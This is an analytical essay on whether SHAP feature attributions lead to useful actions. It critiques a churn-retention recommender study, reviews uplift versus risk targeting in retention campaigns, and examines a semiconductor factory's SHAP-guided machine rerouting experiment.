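$$\text{score}(a) = \bigl[f(x) - f(x_a)\bigr] - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{cost}(a)}{\text{highest cost}}$$

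Here *f(x)* is the customer's current predicted probability of leaving, *f(xₐ)* is the probability after action *a*, and *λ* is the weight on cost. Kim and colleagues set *λ* to 0.25. A 24-month contract that lowers the probability by 0.327 scores 0.327 − 0.25 = 0.077. A 12-month contract that lowers it by 0.168 scores 0.168 − 0.25 × 2.0/3.5, or about 0.025. The method recommends the action with the highest score.

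They compared five ways of choosing an action for the 313 customers.

| Method | Mean predicted risk reduction | Customers whose risk fell | Mean cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.074 | 48.9% | 2.51 | 0.030 |
| Random eligible action | 0.137 | 92.3% | 2.26 | 0.061 |
| SHAP table | 0.168 | 99.7% | 2.00 | 0.084 |
| SHAP table with cost penalty | 0.167 | 99.4% | 2.01 | 0.083 |
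| Simulation | 0.302 | 100% | 3.26 | 0.093 |

The simulation's mean reduction is 80% larger than the SHAP table's, but its actions cost much more, so its advantage per unit of cost is about 10%. The SHAP table beats a random draw by only three percentage points.

The fixed rules did worse than chance, apparently because of the discount. The first rule gives a discount to every customer on a monthly contract who pays 80 dollars or more, and the second gives the remaining monthly customers a 12-month contract. The mean cost of 2.51 fits a group in which about half got the discount and half the contract. Since the risk fell for only 48.9% of customers, the discount seems hardly ever to have lowered it. Perhaps the model's predicted risk for high-paying customers depends on their fibre-optic service rather than the price. A manager who concluded that discounts are useless would make the mistake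 that Dillon and colleagues warned of with their simulated discounts.

### Twelve months or twenty-four

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.168 and 0.302 to the simulation. They argue that a feature's importance for the prediction does not identify the action that lowers the risk most. This is true in general, but their table of actions suggests a simpler reason for most of the gap. It matches both contract and tenure to the 12-month contract, and no feature to the 24-month one. The SHAP table's mean cost of exactly 2.00 and nearly constant risk reduction suggest that almost every customer got the 12-month offer.

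The simulation chose the 24-month contract for most customers. When it could consider all six actions, its mean cost was 3.50, which is the cost of the 24-month contract. Because that is the most expensive action, the simulation must have chosen it for all 313 customers. The mean predicted risk reduction was then 0.327. In the standard setting, a text search first selects the five actions whose descriptions best match the customer's profile. This search dropped the 24-month contract for 14.7% of the customers, so they received a cheaper action, and the mean reduction fell to 0.302. The apparent personalisation in the standard setting therefore comes from the search omitting the 24-month contract for some customers.

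A company could have reached 0.327 without SHAP values or simulation by offering everyone on the list a two-year contract. It could also have come close to 0.327 with the SHAP table by changing one row, so that contract and tenure lead to a two-year contract, because nearly all customers followed that row. Both methods mostly change the contract, but they differ in how long they make it. The version of the SHAP table with a cost penalty does not settle the comparison, because it also has no row that leads to a two-year contract.

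The answer is the same for every customer because the model is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the sum, called the log-odds, into a probability. Replacing a monthly contract with a two-year one changes the sum by the same amount for every customer, whatever their tenure or services. In the paper, this change lowered one customer's probability of leaving from 0.741 to 0.415, a change of about −1.4 in the log-odds. A 12-month contract lowered another customer's probability from 0.756 to 0.604, a change of about −0.7. Costs aside, the action that lowers the sum most is the best one for every customer who is eligible for it. Such a model therefore cannot identify that one customer would stay for technical support and another for a longer contract, and matching offers to individuals depends on such differences.

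### The weight on cost

The result also depends heavily on *λ*. The recommendations are nearly the same at 0.10 and 0.25, but at 0.5 they switch almost entirely to low-cost actions, mainly automatic payment. The mean cost drops from 3.26 to 1.39, and the mean predicted risk reduction drops from 0.302 to 0.122, below the SHAP table's 0.168.

At that weight, the average recommendation scores 0.122 − 0.5 × 1.39/3.5, or about −0.08, so by the formula it is not worth making. The simulation makes a recommendation whenever the predicted risk falls at all, even if the penalty is larger than the fall, so it never recommends leaving a customer alone because of cost.

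Kim and colleagues chose a weight of 0.25 after looking at results for the same 313 customers, because it kept the predicted reduction close to its maximum. A company could instead calculate the weight. If a customer who stays is worth *V* and the action costs *c*, the expected gain is *V* times the risk reduction, minus *c*. Dividing by *V* gives the risk reduction minus *c/V*, which has the same form as the score. So the weight *λ* is the cost of the most expensive action as a share of what the customer is worth. For a customer worth 850 dollars, a weight of 0.25 means the 24-month contract costs the company about 212 dollars, and a weight of 0.5 means it costs 425 dollars. A retention manager can probably say which figure is closer to the real cost, and that determines whether the simulation recommends 24-month contracts or automatic payments.

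### Predicted risk reduction as a yardstick

The same classifier scores the five methods and guides the simulation's search for the best action. Without a cost penalty and with all six actions available, the simulation could not score below the other methods, because it would pick the action that the classifier rates highest for each customer. The comparison can show how far a SHAP table falls short of the classifier's optimum, but not whether more customers would stay. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their figures measure changes in a prediction, not the effects of real offers.

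A real offer is likely to have a different effect, because the simulation changes the record as if the customer had already signed. It includes no discount in return for the 24-month contract, and a customer with a 74% probability of leaving may well refuse. In the model, the 24-month contract lowers the risk about twice as much as the 12-month one. The 12-month offer would therefore reduce churn more if over about twice as many customers accepted it.

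The customers in the model's training data also chose their own contracts. Those who expect to move or change provider avoid a two-year commitment, which partly explains the low departure rate among two-year customers. A binding contract surely has some effect of its own, but these data do not show how much. A larger change does not always have a larger effect, either. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a discount experiment with subscribers in which the smallest discounts reduced departures most.

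Another classifier would give different figures. Kim and colleagues also tried gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and was slightly better at ranking customers by risk. When they raised a simulated discount from 0 to 30% in small steps, its predicted probability did not change at 64% of the steps and jumped at others. They chose logistic regression because its predictions change smoothly. A smooth response is convenient for a simulation but not necessarily correct, and two models that predict about equally well can give different estimates of an offer's effect.

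Research on advice to rejected loan applicants has dealt with the same problem. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) distinguishes acceptance, which means reversing the model's prediction, from improvement, which means changing the real state that the model predicts. For a phone company, acceptance would be a lower predicted risk of leaving, and improvement would be a customer who stays. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), existing methods typically optimise only the prediction, and acting on their advice can make the model less accurate. The same could happen here. If the company moved its riskiest customers to two-year contracts, next year's data would contain many two-year customers who want to leave, and the contract would become a weaker sign of loyalty.

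Predicted risk reduction is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking the lookup table and the model before making any offers. It can show that the table has no row for an action that lowers the predicted risk, as it did here, or that an action such as the discount leaves the score unchanged.

In *CARRE*, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o writes two or three sentences telling the employee why the chosen action suits the customer. Four people rated these explanations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the customer's data, feasibility, coherence and overall quality, which could have provided a separate check. But their agreement was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.003 and 0.175), so Kim and colleagues discarded the ratings. They replaced the raters with two language models, GPT-4o itself and Meta's Llama 3.3, whose average scores ranged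 from 4.02 to 5.00. Llama gave every explanation full marks for feasibility.

Those scores deserve little weight. For one customer, GPT-4o applied the classification rules in the wrong order and named the wrong reason for leaving, yet both models gave its explanation full marks. Another customer's recorded reason was trouble with payments, and the simulation had chosen the 24-month contract. GPT-4o explained that a two-year contract would make billing more predictable. Both models gave this 3 out of 5 for faithfulness and coherence, which seems generous. GPT-4o had also suggested its own action for each customer, based on the reason for leaving, and this matched the simulation's choice in only 3 of 135 cases. Most explanations therefore have to justify a different action from the one GPT-4o suggested for the stated reason.

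IBM's fuller version of the file would allow a better test of the reasons because it records why customers said they left. Near San Diego, the most common answer was that a competitor had made a better offer. The file also lists the last marketing offer each customer accepted, but not which customers declined one, so even this version cannot be used to measure the effect of an offer.

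## Retention campaigns: customers at risk and customers who respond

To measure what an offer achieves, a company has to make it to some customers and withhold it from similar ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a phone company does this within each of two customer groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave without the offer | 60% | 30% |
| Leave with the offer | 58% | 20% |
| Customers kept per 1,000 offers | 20 | 100 |
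| Highest cost per offer that pays, if a customer who stays is worth 300 euros | 6 euros | 30 euros |

A classifier that predicts who will leave ranks group A highest, but a thousand offers keep five times as many customers in group B as in group A. At 20 euros per offer, the campaign loses money in group A and makes money in group B. Perhaps many customers in group A have already signed with a competitor, while those in group B are still deciding.

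The fall in the share who leave is the uplift, or treatment effect. Let *Y(0)* be 1 if a customer leaves without the offer and 0 otherwise, and let *Y(1)* be the same for a customer who gets the offer. For customers with features *x*, the uplift is

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(0) \mid X = x] - E[Y(1) \mid X = x]$$

The first term is the risk. Each customer either gets the offer or doesn't, so nobody can observe both terms for the same person. Analysts therefore compare similar customers who did and didn't get the offer, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. An uplift model uses the results of a randomized trial to estimate *τ(x)* from the customer's features.

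### Two experiments on whom to contact

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, asked whether companies should aim retention offers at the customers most likely to leave. Researchers had published many models for finding these customers, but she wrote that no researcher had checked whether they were the best people to contact.

Ascarza used two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal message for some members, and a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they recharged their accounts. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"* describes the procedure, in which the company first tries the offer on a random sample of customers and keeps a control group. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, then use customers' demographics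 and past behaviour to estimate how much the offer changes each customer's chance of leaving. The company makes the offer to the remaining customers with the largest estimated reductions in that chance.

Choosing customers by their response to the campaign instead of their risk of leaving lowered churn, the share of customers who leave, by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the riskiest customers raised churn. The results differed, so the two rules evidently picked different customers.

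These figures come from simulations with the field data, as Grewal notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, the announcement of another prize for the paper. The simulations are possible because the offer was randomly assigned, so any list of customers a rule might pick contains some who received it and some who didn't. The 4.1 to 8.7 points are therefore estimates of what a campaign would have achieved, and a real one might do worse.

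Ascarza concludes that retention programmes sometimes fail because companies target the wrong customers, even when the incentive is right. Lookup tables that match features to offers only help a company choose the incentive. If she is right, a company that applies such a table to its riskiest customers may still target the wrong people, even if the table picks suitable offers.

### A recommendation that raised churn

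An offer can also do harm. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) worked with a South American mobile operator whose customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month. Many regularly used more than that and paid extra, although a larger plan would have been cheaper. Earlier studies had linked such overspending to leaving, so the managers hoped a better plan would keep these customers. A retention manager who saw overspending near the top of a SHAP chart would probably reason the same way.

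The experiment covered 64,147 customers who would have saved money on a larger plan. The operator left a random 10,058 of them alone and phoned the other 54,089 to recommend one of its two largest plans, promising an extra 15 dollars of credit in each of the next three months to those who switched. Over those three months, 6.4% of the control group left, compared with 10.0% of those it phoned. The uplift in retention was −3.6 points, so roughly 1,900 more customers left than would have without the campaign.

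Only 828 customers accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left. Comparing them with the control group would have made the campaign look successful to a manager, because customers chose whether to accept and those already thinking of leaving had little reason to. The campaign did its damage among the 53,261 customers who did not accept, of whom 10.1% left. A projection based on the share who accept, like Gaddamwar's for IBM's data, cannot account for losses among those who don't.

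Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that customers usually stay with their provider out of inertia, and the call reminded them how easy it is to switch. In the three months after the campaign, 8.2% of customers who had turned down the offer still moved to another of the operator's plans, compared with 6.5% of the control group. The difference remained after an adjustment for self-selection. It is unknown whether the customers who left went to a competitor, so the last step of this explanation is a guess.

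The other explanation is that the call drew attention to past spending. The call did more harm among customers whose usage varied a lot from month to month (4.8 points, against 2.7 for steadier users) and among those whose usage was falling (4.6 points, against 2.4 for the rest). Ascarza and colleagues say these customers were already more likely to leave, and conclude that the call was worst for the people at highest risk.

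The control group supports that conclusion only weakly. Without a call, customers with falling usage left slightly less often than the others (6.3% against 6.6%), and those with variable usage left only slightly more often (6.7% against 6.1%). In this experiment, the two traits mostly predicted who would react badly to the call. Targeting customers by these traits would not have made the campaign reduce churn, because the call raised churn in both halves of every split.

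### Why a SHAP value on a risk model is not an effect

A model trained on customers who received no offer estimates only the first term of the uplift formula. In the invented example, with groups of equal size, the average risk is 45%, so the model's SHAP values add up to +15 points for a customer in group A and −15 for one in group B. The uplifts of 2 and 10 points also depend on how many customers leave after an offer, and the training data include no customers who received one. If the company replaced a discount with a phone call, the uplift could turn negative without changing any SHAP value.

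Real data often include customers whom earlier campaigns reached, which can make the problem worse. If the South American operator had trained a risk model on all 64,147 customers without recording who got a call, the model would have rated customers with falling usage as higher risk, because they left more often overall. Its SHAP values would have made a reaction to the company's own campaign look like a trait of the customers.

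The offer is also missing from the features. Kim and colleagues changed the contract entry in a customer's record, but this doesn't account for the fact that an offer may prompt the customer to compare prices. Even when the record lists past offers, somebody chose who would get them, which is why discounts looked harmful in the subscription company that Dillon and colleagues simulated. Double machine learning worked for advertising there, but it still estimated a large negative effect for discounts because the data did not include customers' need for the product.

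A feature can stand in for such an unrecorded cause, as the number of bug reports did for need, and it can also mask part of another feature's effect. In the simulation, sales calls helped renewal partly by leading to other contacts with the customer. The model included those contacts as a separate feature and attributed most of the effect to them, so the SHAP values understated the effect of sales calls. A model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the true effect.

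SHAP values matched the true effect of the regional economy, which was unrelated to the other influences on renewal. A company cannot change the economy, but it can make one of its own features independent in the same way by assigning it at random. If the sales staff had assigned discounts at random, the discounts would not have depended on customers' need. Where a company cannot assign the action itself, it can randomly encourage some customers to take it, for example by sending an email about a new function, and estimate the action's effect by comparing them with the customers it did not encourage.

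Mismar and colleagues want to analyze treatment effects alongside churn prediction at their mobile operator. They use "actionability gap" for cases where nobody can act on an insight or where acting on it produces no uplift.

### The case for using risk anyway

Risk models are easy to build because every company knows which customers left, but uplift models need trials. With the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 20% chance of missing a real effect, a company needs about 300 customers with the offer and 300 without to detect the fall from 30% to 20% in group B, and about 9,500 of each to detect the fall from 60% to 58% in group A. Training an uplift model takes even more customers because the model has to compare many small groups.

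Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, add that the trials cost money, since the company treats people who don't need the offer and withholds it from people who would benefit. They also argue that a good decision doesn't require an accurate estimate. Suppose an offer is profitable whenever the uplift exceeds 5 points. A model that predicts 30 points for a customer whose true uplift is 10 still leads to the right decision, while a model that predicts 4 points when the truth is 6 leads to the wrong one, despite its much smaller error. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) similarly argues that scores never meant to measure effects are good enough for targeting if they separate people with large effects from people with small ones.

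Their example uses data from Criteo, an advertising company that showed an ad to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. One decision tree estimated the ad's effect on purchases and similar conversions. A second tree, trained on the 15% who had not seen the ad, predicted only who would convert without seeing it. Targeting the users with the highest predictions from the second tree produced at least as many conversions, at any given cost, as targeting those with the largest estimated effects.

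This defence transfers poorly to retention, because an advertiser uses such a model to pick the people most likely to do what the company wants, while a retention manager picks those least likely to. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* reports a 2023 field experiment on reminding students to renew their applications for US federal financial aid. Reminding the students least likely to apply on their own, which is the natural rule, did significantly worse than targeting by estimated effect, and according to the paper it achieved the opposite of what it was meant to.

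Contacting high-risk customers can still work. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a large telecommunications company phoned a random selection of its likely churners. The calls reduced their churn rate by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. This result doesn't show whether the same calls would have helped other customers more.

A company that already has a risk model could run a modest trial to find out whether the customers most at risk also respond most to an offer. Fernández-Loría and Provost point out that checking a targeting rule usually takes much less data than training an uplift model. The company could make the offer to randomly chosen customers at high, medium and low risk and compare the uplift in each group. Feature attributions can help it choose which offers and groups to include. Similarly, one semiconductor factory listed its most relevant production steps before testing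 them by experiment.

Analysts can also compute SHAP values for the uplift model itself, and Dillon and colleagues note that many causal analysis packages include the function. These values divide the estimated response to a particular offer among the customer's features, which helps a manager describe who responds. They still don't show that changing a feature would make a customer respond more.

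### Recent comparisons

Studies that compare the two rules mostly favour targeting by effect (uplift), though often by less than Ascarza found. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) used five data sets and found that the relationship between risk and effect varied by field. Targeting by effect did at least as well as targeting by risk on all five, even when the effect estimates were fairly badly biased, but on some the confidence intervals overlapped strongly. The result held when the researchers gave extra weight to helping people at high risk.

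*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025) compares two ways of choosing which customers receive retention messages at an unnamed subscription service. The service had been contacting every customer with a retention score below 0.391, or 34.7% of customers. An uplift model trained on a randomised experiment selected only 6.5%. It left out customers with very low retention scores because they had reacted badly to the messages.

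To estimate what each rule would have achieved, Sapru took the customers whose random assignment matched the rule and weighted them to represent everyone. In the simplest version, the uplift rule retained 95.8% of customers and the old rule 92.4%. In a version that corrects for chance imbalances in the weights, the figures were 93.4% and 93.0%. The second gap is so small that the uplift rule's main benefit may be the saving on messages. Sapru also reports a relative improvement of 2.35%, but the two pairs of figures imply 3.7% and 0.4%. A second uplift model did hardly better than the old rule on either calculation, so a company can't count on an uplift model to beat its risk score. The paper's online test covered spending thresholds for rewards, not the retention rule.

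*LCM-Promo* (2026), by contrast, describes a live test in which the food delivery company iFood used an uplift model for promotions to win back customers who had stopped ordering. Compared with a method based on averages for customer segments, the model raised conversions by 1% and cut promotion costs by 6%, and iFood then used it for all such customers. The test shows the value of finer estimates of response, but it did not include a risk model, so it doesn't show whether targeting by response works better than targeting by risk.

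The best recent arguments for targeting people by risk are practical and moral. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the effects of an intervention are much harder to estimate than risk, and that there can be strong moral reasons to help people in the greatest need first, even if others would benefit more. The moral argument matters for a public service with scarce places, but a phone company has no comparable duty to the customers most likely to leave.

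### From customers kept to profit

Uplift alone doesn't account for how much a customer is worth. Suppose an 8-euro offer lowers one customer's chance of leaving by 10 percentage points and another's by 4, but the first customer is worth 100 euros to the company and the second 900. The expected net gain is 2 euros for the first and 28 for the second, so ranking by uplift puts them in the wrong order.

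*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* builds this into the training of the model. It predicts the financial effect of the offer on each customer, including later payments and the cost of the offer, and penalises prediction errors more heavily when more profit is at stake. It also calculates how many customers to include in the campaign. In two field experiments, this method led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models. In the mobile operator's data, Mismar and colleagues found that the risk of leaving rises as a customer's value falls, and that high-value customers are more likely to switch to cheaper plans or use the service less than to leave. A list sorted by risk would therefore favour the least valuable customers and miss much of the loss from more valuable ones.

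The profit from a retention offer may take years to appear, and a company that waited for it would learn nothing in the meantime. *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, which reports the experiment where the smallest discounts worked best, uses early signals to predict long-term results and chooses whom to target based on those predictions. This works only if the early signals capture how the offer affects later behaviour. Otherwise, a discount that keeps customers for three months but loses them when it expires would look better than it is.

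Most companies run many trials and analyse each on its own. In *Learning from Many Experiments*, Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) analyse randomised campaigns jointly and separate three sources of variation in their effects: the customer's responsiveness, the campaign's design and its timing. If a text message fails in December, such an analysis can help the company tell whether it chose the wrong customers, the wrong message or the wrong month.

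## A semiconductor factory: from important process steps to a change of machines

Manufacturing is a good place to test whether a feature-relevance explanation leads to a useful action. Silicon wafers do not react to a change of plan, whereas a customer may leave because of a phone call. A factory can also split one batch of wafers into groups and process each group differently. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) reports such a test with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which makes high-power semiconductors in Lenzburg, Switzerland.

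The chips start as thin slices of silicon called wafers. A batch of 25 wafers passes through 200 processes, such as growing an insulating layer or etching away part of the surface. The factory then cuts each wafer into 62 transistor chips, tests them and scraps those that fail. The yield is the share of chips that pass. Nobody knows it until the end, so a fault in process 25 can stay hidden through another 175 processes.

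Hitachi ABB supplied data on 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips. Each batch had 3,614 recorded parameters, including gas pressures inside machines, the thickness of layers and the number of particles on the wafers. To keep the true yields confidential, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch scores 0 and the best 100. On this scale the average is 82.1, and half the batches are above 85.5. About one in ten batches scores below 65, which the company considers poor.

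Senoner and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on 957 batches and kept the other 240 for testing. The model predicts the yield, a continuous number, rather than a class. The same reasoning applies to classifiers, because SHAP values can divide up any numerical output, including a probability. If Hitachi ABB had labelled every batch below 65 as bad and trained a classifier, the same steps would have worked, with contributions in percentage points of probability instead of points of yield. In *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) train such a classifier on wafers from a research factory in Albany, New York, and attribute its probability to the measurements. Predicting the yield keeps the difference between a batch at 66 and one at 95, and it gives contributions in the unit that a production manager cares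 about.

On the test batches, the model's average error was 6.2 points, compared with 9.1 for guessing the average every time. Based on its squared errors, the model accounts for a little under half of the variation in yield. The SHAP values can't reveal the causes of the rest, such as an unmeasured flaw in the raw silicon.

### From 3,614 parameters to two processes

Engineers organise their work by process, so Senoner and colleagues added up the SHAP values of all the parameters that belong to each one. The importance of process *k* is

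$$\Theta_k = \sum_{j \in P_k} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

where *M* is the number of batches, *Pₖ* the set of parameters recorded at process *k*, and *φ* the SHAP value of parameter *j* for batch *i*. The inner part is the usual global importance of a single parameter.

The sum solves a problem that came up with the phone customers, where the model had split one fact between tenure and total charges. Several measurements from one machine often move together, and SHAP divides the credit among them. The sum recombines that credit. However, two parameters with opposite contributions in the same batch both add to the importance of their process, even if their contributions cancel out.

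For about 99% of the parameters, the mean absolute SHAP value was below 0.1 points of yield. Process 25, an implantation step that introduces impurities into the silicon, stood out with an importance of 4.18 from its 63 parameters, as did process 166, an etching step, with 2.30 from its 173 parameters. Of the 200 processes, 159 had an importance below 0.1.

Hitachi ABB agreed to test only two changes because the production lines were busy and the wafers were expensive.

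### What the engineers had to add

The ranking showed the engineers where to look, but not what to do. All the parameters recorded at these two processes were measurements that nobody could set directly. For example, if a high particle count lowers the yield, an engineer can't just set the count to a lower value.

The company's process engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on the machine. Three machines could carry out process 25 and four could carry out process 166, and the factory was free to prefer one over the others, so the candidate action was to change the route of the wafers. Senoner and colleagues consulted the engineers only at this point because listing the possible actions for all 200 processes would have taken too much expert time. In the ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, Netland similarly says that fixing the sources of error will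 still take "a great deal of technical expertise and human creativity".

To choose among the machines, Senoner and colleagues averaged the SHAP values again, this time keeping the signs. The score of action *q* at process *k* is

$$\Psi_k^q = \frac{1}{|I_k^q|} \sum_{i \in I_k^q} \sum_{j \in P_k} \phi_j^{(i)}$$

where *I* is the set of batches that had received the action, which here means the batches that a particular machine had handled. The machine doesn't have to be a feature of the model, as long as the factory has recorded which machine handled which batch.

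An invented example shows how the two formulas differ. Four batches go through a process with two parameters. Three of the batches run on machine A and one runs on machine B.

| Batch | Machine | SHAP value of pressure | SHAP value of particle count | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| 2 | A | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | A | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | B | −1 | −5 | −6 |

The mean absolute value is 1.0 for pressure and 2.5 for the particle count, so the importance of the process is their sum, 3.5. Machine A's score is +2, the average of 3, 1 and 2, and machine B's is −6. An engineer who knew only the importance of 3.5 could not tell which machine to use.

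These are the scores at Hitachi ABB.

| Process | Machine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (implantation) | QI613 | −13.40 |
| 25 (implantation) | QI614 | −11.42 |
| 25 (implantation) | QI615 | +2.40 |
| 166 (etching) | QP211 | −0.86 |
| 166 (etching) | QP212 | +1.57 |
| 166 (etching) | QP232 | −12.54 |
| 166 (etching) | QP233 | −13.48 |

The recommendation was to send all wafers through QI615 and QP212. Hitachi ABB confirmed that this would not create a bottleneck, which SHAP values do not show either. The other machines could take over implantation and etching steps that, according to the model, had no influence on yield.

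This method can only score actions that already occur in the data, so it could not score a repair of QP233, a new machine or a new recipe. It also cannot detect faults that affect every batch. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the same wrong temperature, so the model cannot learn that temperature matters. Manufacturers find such faults by deliberately varying the settings.

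The scores are also averages over batches that the factory assigned to machines by schedule rather than at random, so, like all SHAP values, they are weak evidence of an effect. Among the 240 test batches, those that had gone through both recommended machines had a yield 22.7 points higher than the rest. But these batches may have differed in other ways, so the researchers wanted an experiment.

### Twenty-four wafers

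Hitachi ABB divided a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six. The groups went through different machines at processes 25 and 166 and the same machines at every other process. The control group went through the lowest-scoring machine at each of the two processes.

The last column of the table is a rough forecast, calculated by adding the two machines' scores to the average yield of 82.1.

| Group | Process 25 | Process 166 | Measured yield | Forecast from the scores |
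|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (control) | QI613 | QP233 | 38.2 | 55.2 |
| 2 | QI615 | QP233 | 50.6 | 71.0 |
| 3 | QI613 | QP212 | 85.7 | 70.3 |
| 4 | QI615 | QP212 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

The recommended combination did best, and the forecast for it was almost exact. The other three forecasts were off by 15 to 20 points. Changing the etching machine alone raised the yield by 47.5 points and changing the implantation machine alone by only 12.4, although the scores implied similar gains and implantation ranked as the more important process.

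Senoner and colleagues attribute this to how often the factory had used the bad machines. The importance of a process is an average over all batches, and QI613 and QI614 had handled more batches than QP232 and QP233. Because a process's contributions average about zero over all batches, we can roughly estimate from the scores that one batch in six went through a bad implantation machine and at most one in nine through a bad etching machine. The ranking makes sense for a manager who wants to improve total production, because a moderate fault in many batches can do more harm than a severe fault in a few.

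This explains the order of the ranking but not the size of the gains in the experiment. How often the factory used each machine in the past doesn't matter for a single batch, and the scores implied gains of 15.8 points for implantation and 15.1 for etching. The scores apparently understated the harm QP233 does, at least in this batch.

Changing both machines also raised the yield by only 47.8 points, less than the sum of the separate gains, 12.4 plus 47.5, or 59.9. Once the wafers were going through the good etching machine, changing the implantation machine added only 0.3 points. Senoner and colleagues say this is because damaged chips can't be restored, but that should make the joint gain larger than the sum. If each machine ruined some chips independently, a few chips would suffer both kinds of damage, and only changing both machines would save them. Perhaps the implantation fault matters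 mainly when the bad etching machine follows, or perhaps six wafers per group are too few to measure the smaller effect. Either way, a company with the budget for one test would have picked the implantation process and missed most of the gain in this batch.

After the experiment, production experts at Hitachi ABB suggested physical causes. The two bad implantation machines tend to contaminate the wafers with particles. At the etching step, one type of machine has a loading mechanism that scratches the wafer in four places. These explanations add a lot to the evidence from 24 wafers, since an engineer can look for scratches at the four positions. They also point to repairing the loader, an action that had no score, and raise a doubt about moving the bad etching machines to other steps. The model found no harm at those steps, but the loader may scratch every wafer it handles, so the factory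 should check.

### Three measures of the improvement

The ETH Board reports that the control group lost more than four times as many chips as the group with both changes. The comparison is fair as an experiment but shows little about normal production, because fewer than one batch in fifty would go through a bad machine at both processes if the schedule assigned the machines independently.

Hitachi ABB therefore compared the fourth group with the average of the 1,197 earlier batches and found a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, the share of chips that fail. This is closer to what the factory could expect from rerouting all its wafers. However, the earlier batches were made at other times, so a good or bad day in the factory would distort the comparison. The fourth group's yield of 86.0 is also hardly above the median batch's 85.5, so the factory benefits by avoiding very bad batches. This was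 the purpose of the method, which targets the causes of variation.

Each group contained 372 chips, but the effective sample is smaller because chips on the same wafer share its history and all 24 wafers came from one batch. Senoner and colleagues give no margin of error for the four yields. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 47 points, but it could easily account for one of 0.3 points and perhaps for much of the 12.4-point difference.

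The third figure is the largest. After the experiment, Hitachi ABB applied the method to another transistor chip, whose low yield nobody had been able to explain. The model pointed to two etching processes, and the engineers made a change to each. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June, and the improvement lasted throughout the two months.

This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed in the summer of 2020 could have contributed to the drop. The company also chose the product because it was doing badly, and products that do badly partly through bad luck tend to recover somewhat by themselves. The difference is statistically significant, which makes random variation between the two periods an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out these other causes. Still, a drop by half is large enough that the two changes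 probably caused much of it.

### Would the engineers have found the machines anyway?

Senoner and colleagues didn't compare their method with the unaided choices of managers or engineers. For the second product, Hitachi ABB confirmed that its standard tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not detected the two processes, which is good evidence that the project found something new. But the researchers also spent time on the problem, and the engineers might have found the faulty machines themselves with the same time and data. To test this directly, the researchers could have asked the engineers to name two changes before showing them any SHAP values, then tried both sets of changes on the same batch.

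The researchers compared their method with simpler statistics, including a lasso, which is a linear regression with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. For the first product, the lasso kept only one of the 3,614 parameters. It came from process 25 and was the only parameter whose correlation with the yield exceeded 0.25. The lasso gave no weight to any parameter of the etching process, where the change of machines later had the larger effect. For the second product, it set every weight to zero, even with squared terms and interactions added, so a manager who relied on it would have concluded that nothing in the data was related to the yield.

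A single decision tree came closer to the accuracy of the gradient boosting model, with an average error of 6.7 points against 6.2. But its splits suggested that machine QP233, which the experiment showed to be the worst, did no harm. A random forest ranked the processes in nearly the same order as the gradient boosting model and recommended the same two machines.

These comparisons mostly test the model behind the SHAP values. The paper doesn't test a simpler method, which is to compare the average yield of the batches that each machine handled. Suppose 50 of the 957 training batches had gone through QP233 and their average yield was 13 points lower, as the score suggests. The standard deviation of the yield is 12.3 points, so the average of 50 batches has a standard error of about 1.7. A gap of 13 points would be hard to miss, even among several hundred machines. The schedule may send the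 same batches through several bad machines, and a model can separate their effects better than this comparison can. But the comparison needs no SHAP values, and a factory could try it in an afternoon.

### Objections from chip researchers

In *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, IBM researchers Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) object to the use of Shapley values in chip factories. They write that several studies, including the Hitachi ABB study, pay little attention to the order of the process steps and depend on an arbitrary reference point.

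Miyaguchi and colleagues make the argument more fully. A Shapley value adds the features in different orders, and in a factory many of these orders correspond to routes that no wafer could take, such as forming a pattern without etching. It is unclear what the model's predictions for such routes mean. Using the average over all wafers as the reference is also a problem, because it ignores that wafers in the same lot go through the factory together. Finally, they object that SHAP values explain the prediction, while an engineer often wants to know why a wafer turned out worse than predicted.

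Their alternative adds the measurements only in the order in which the factory takes them. This leaves a single order, and the score of measurement *i* becomes

$$s_i = f(x_1, \dots, x_i, b_{i+1}, \dots, b_D) - f(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, b_i, \dots, b_D)$$

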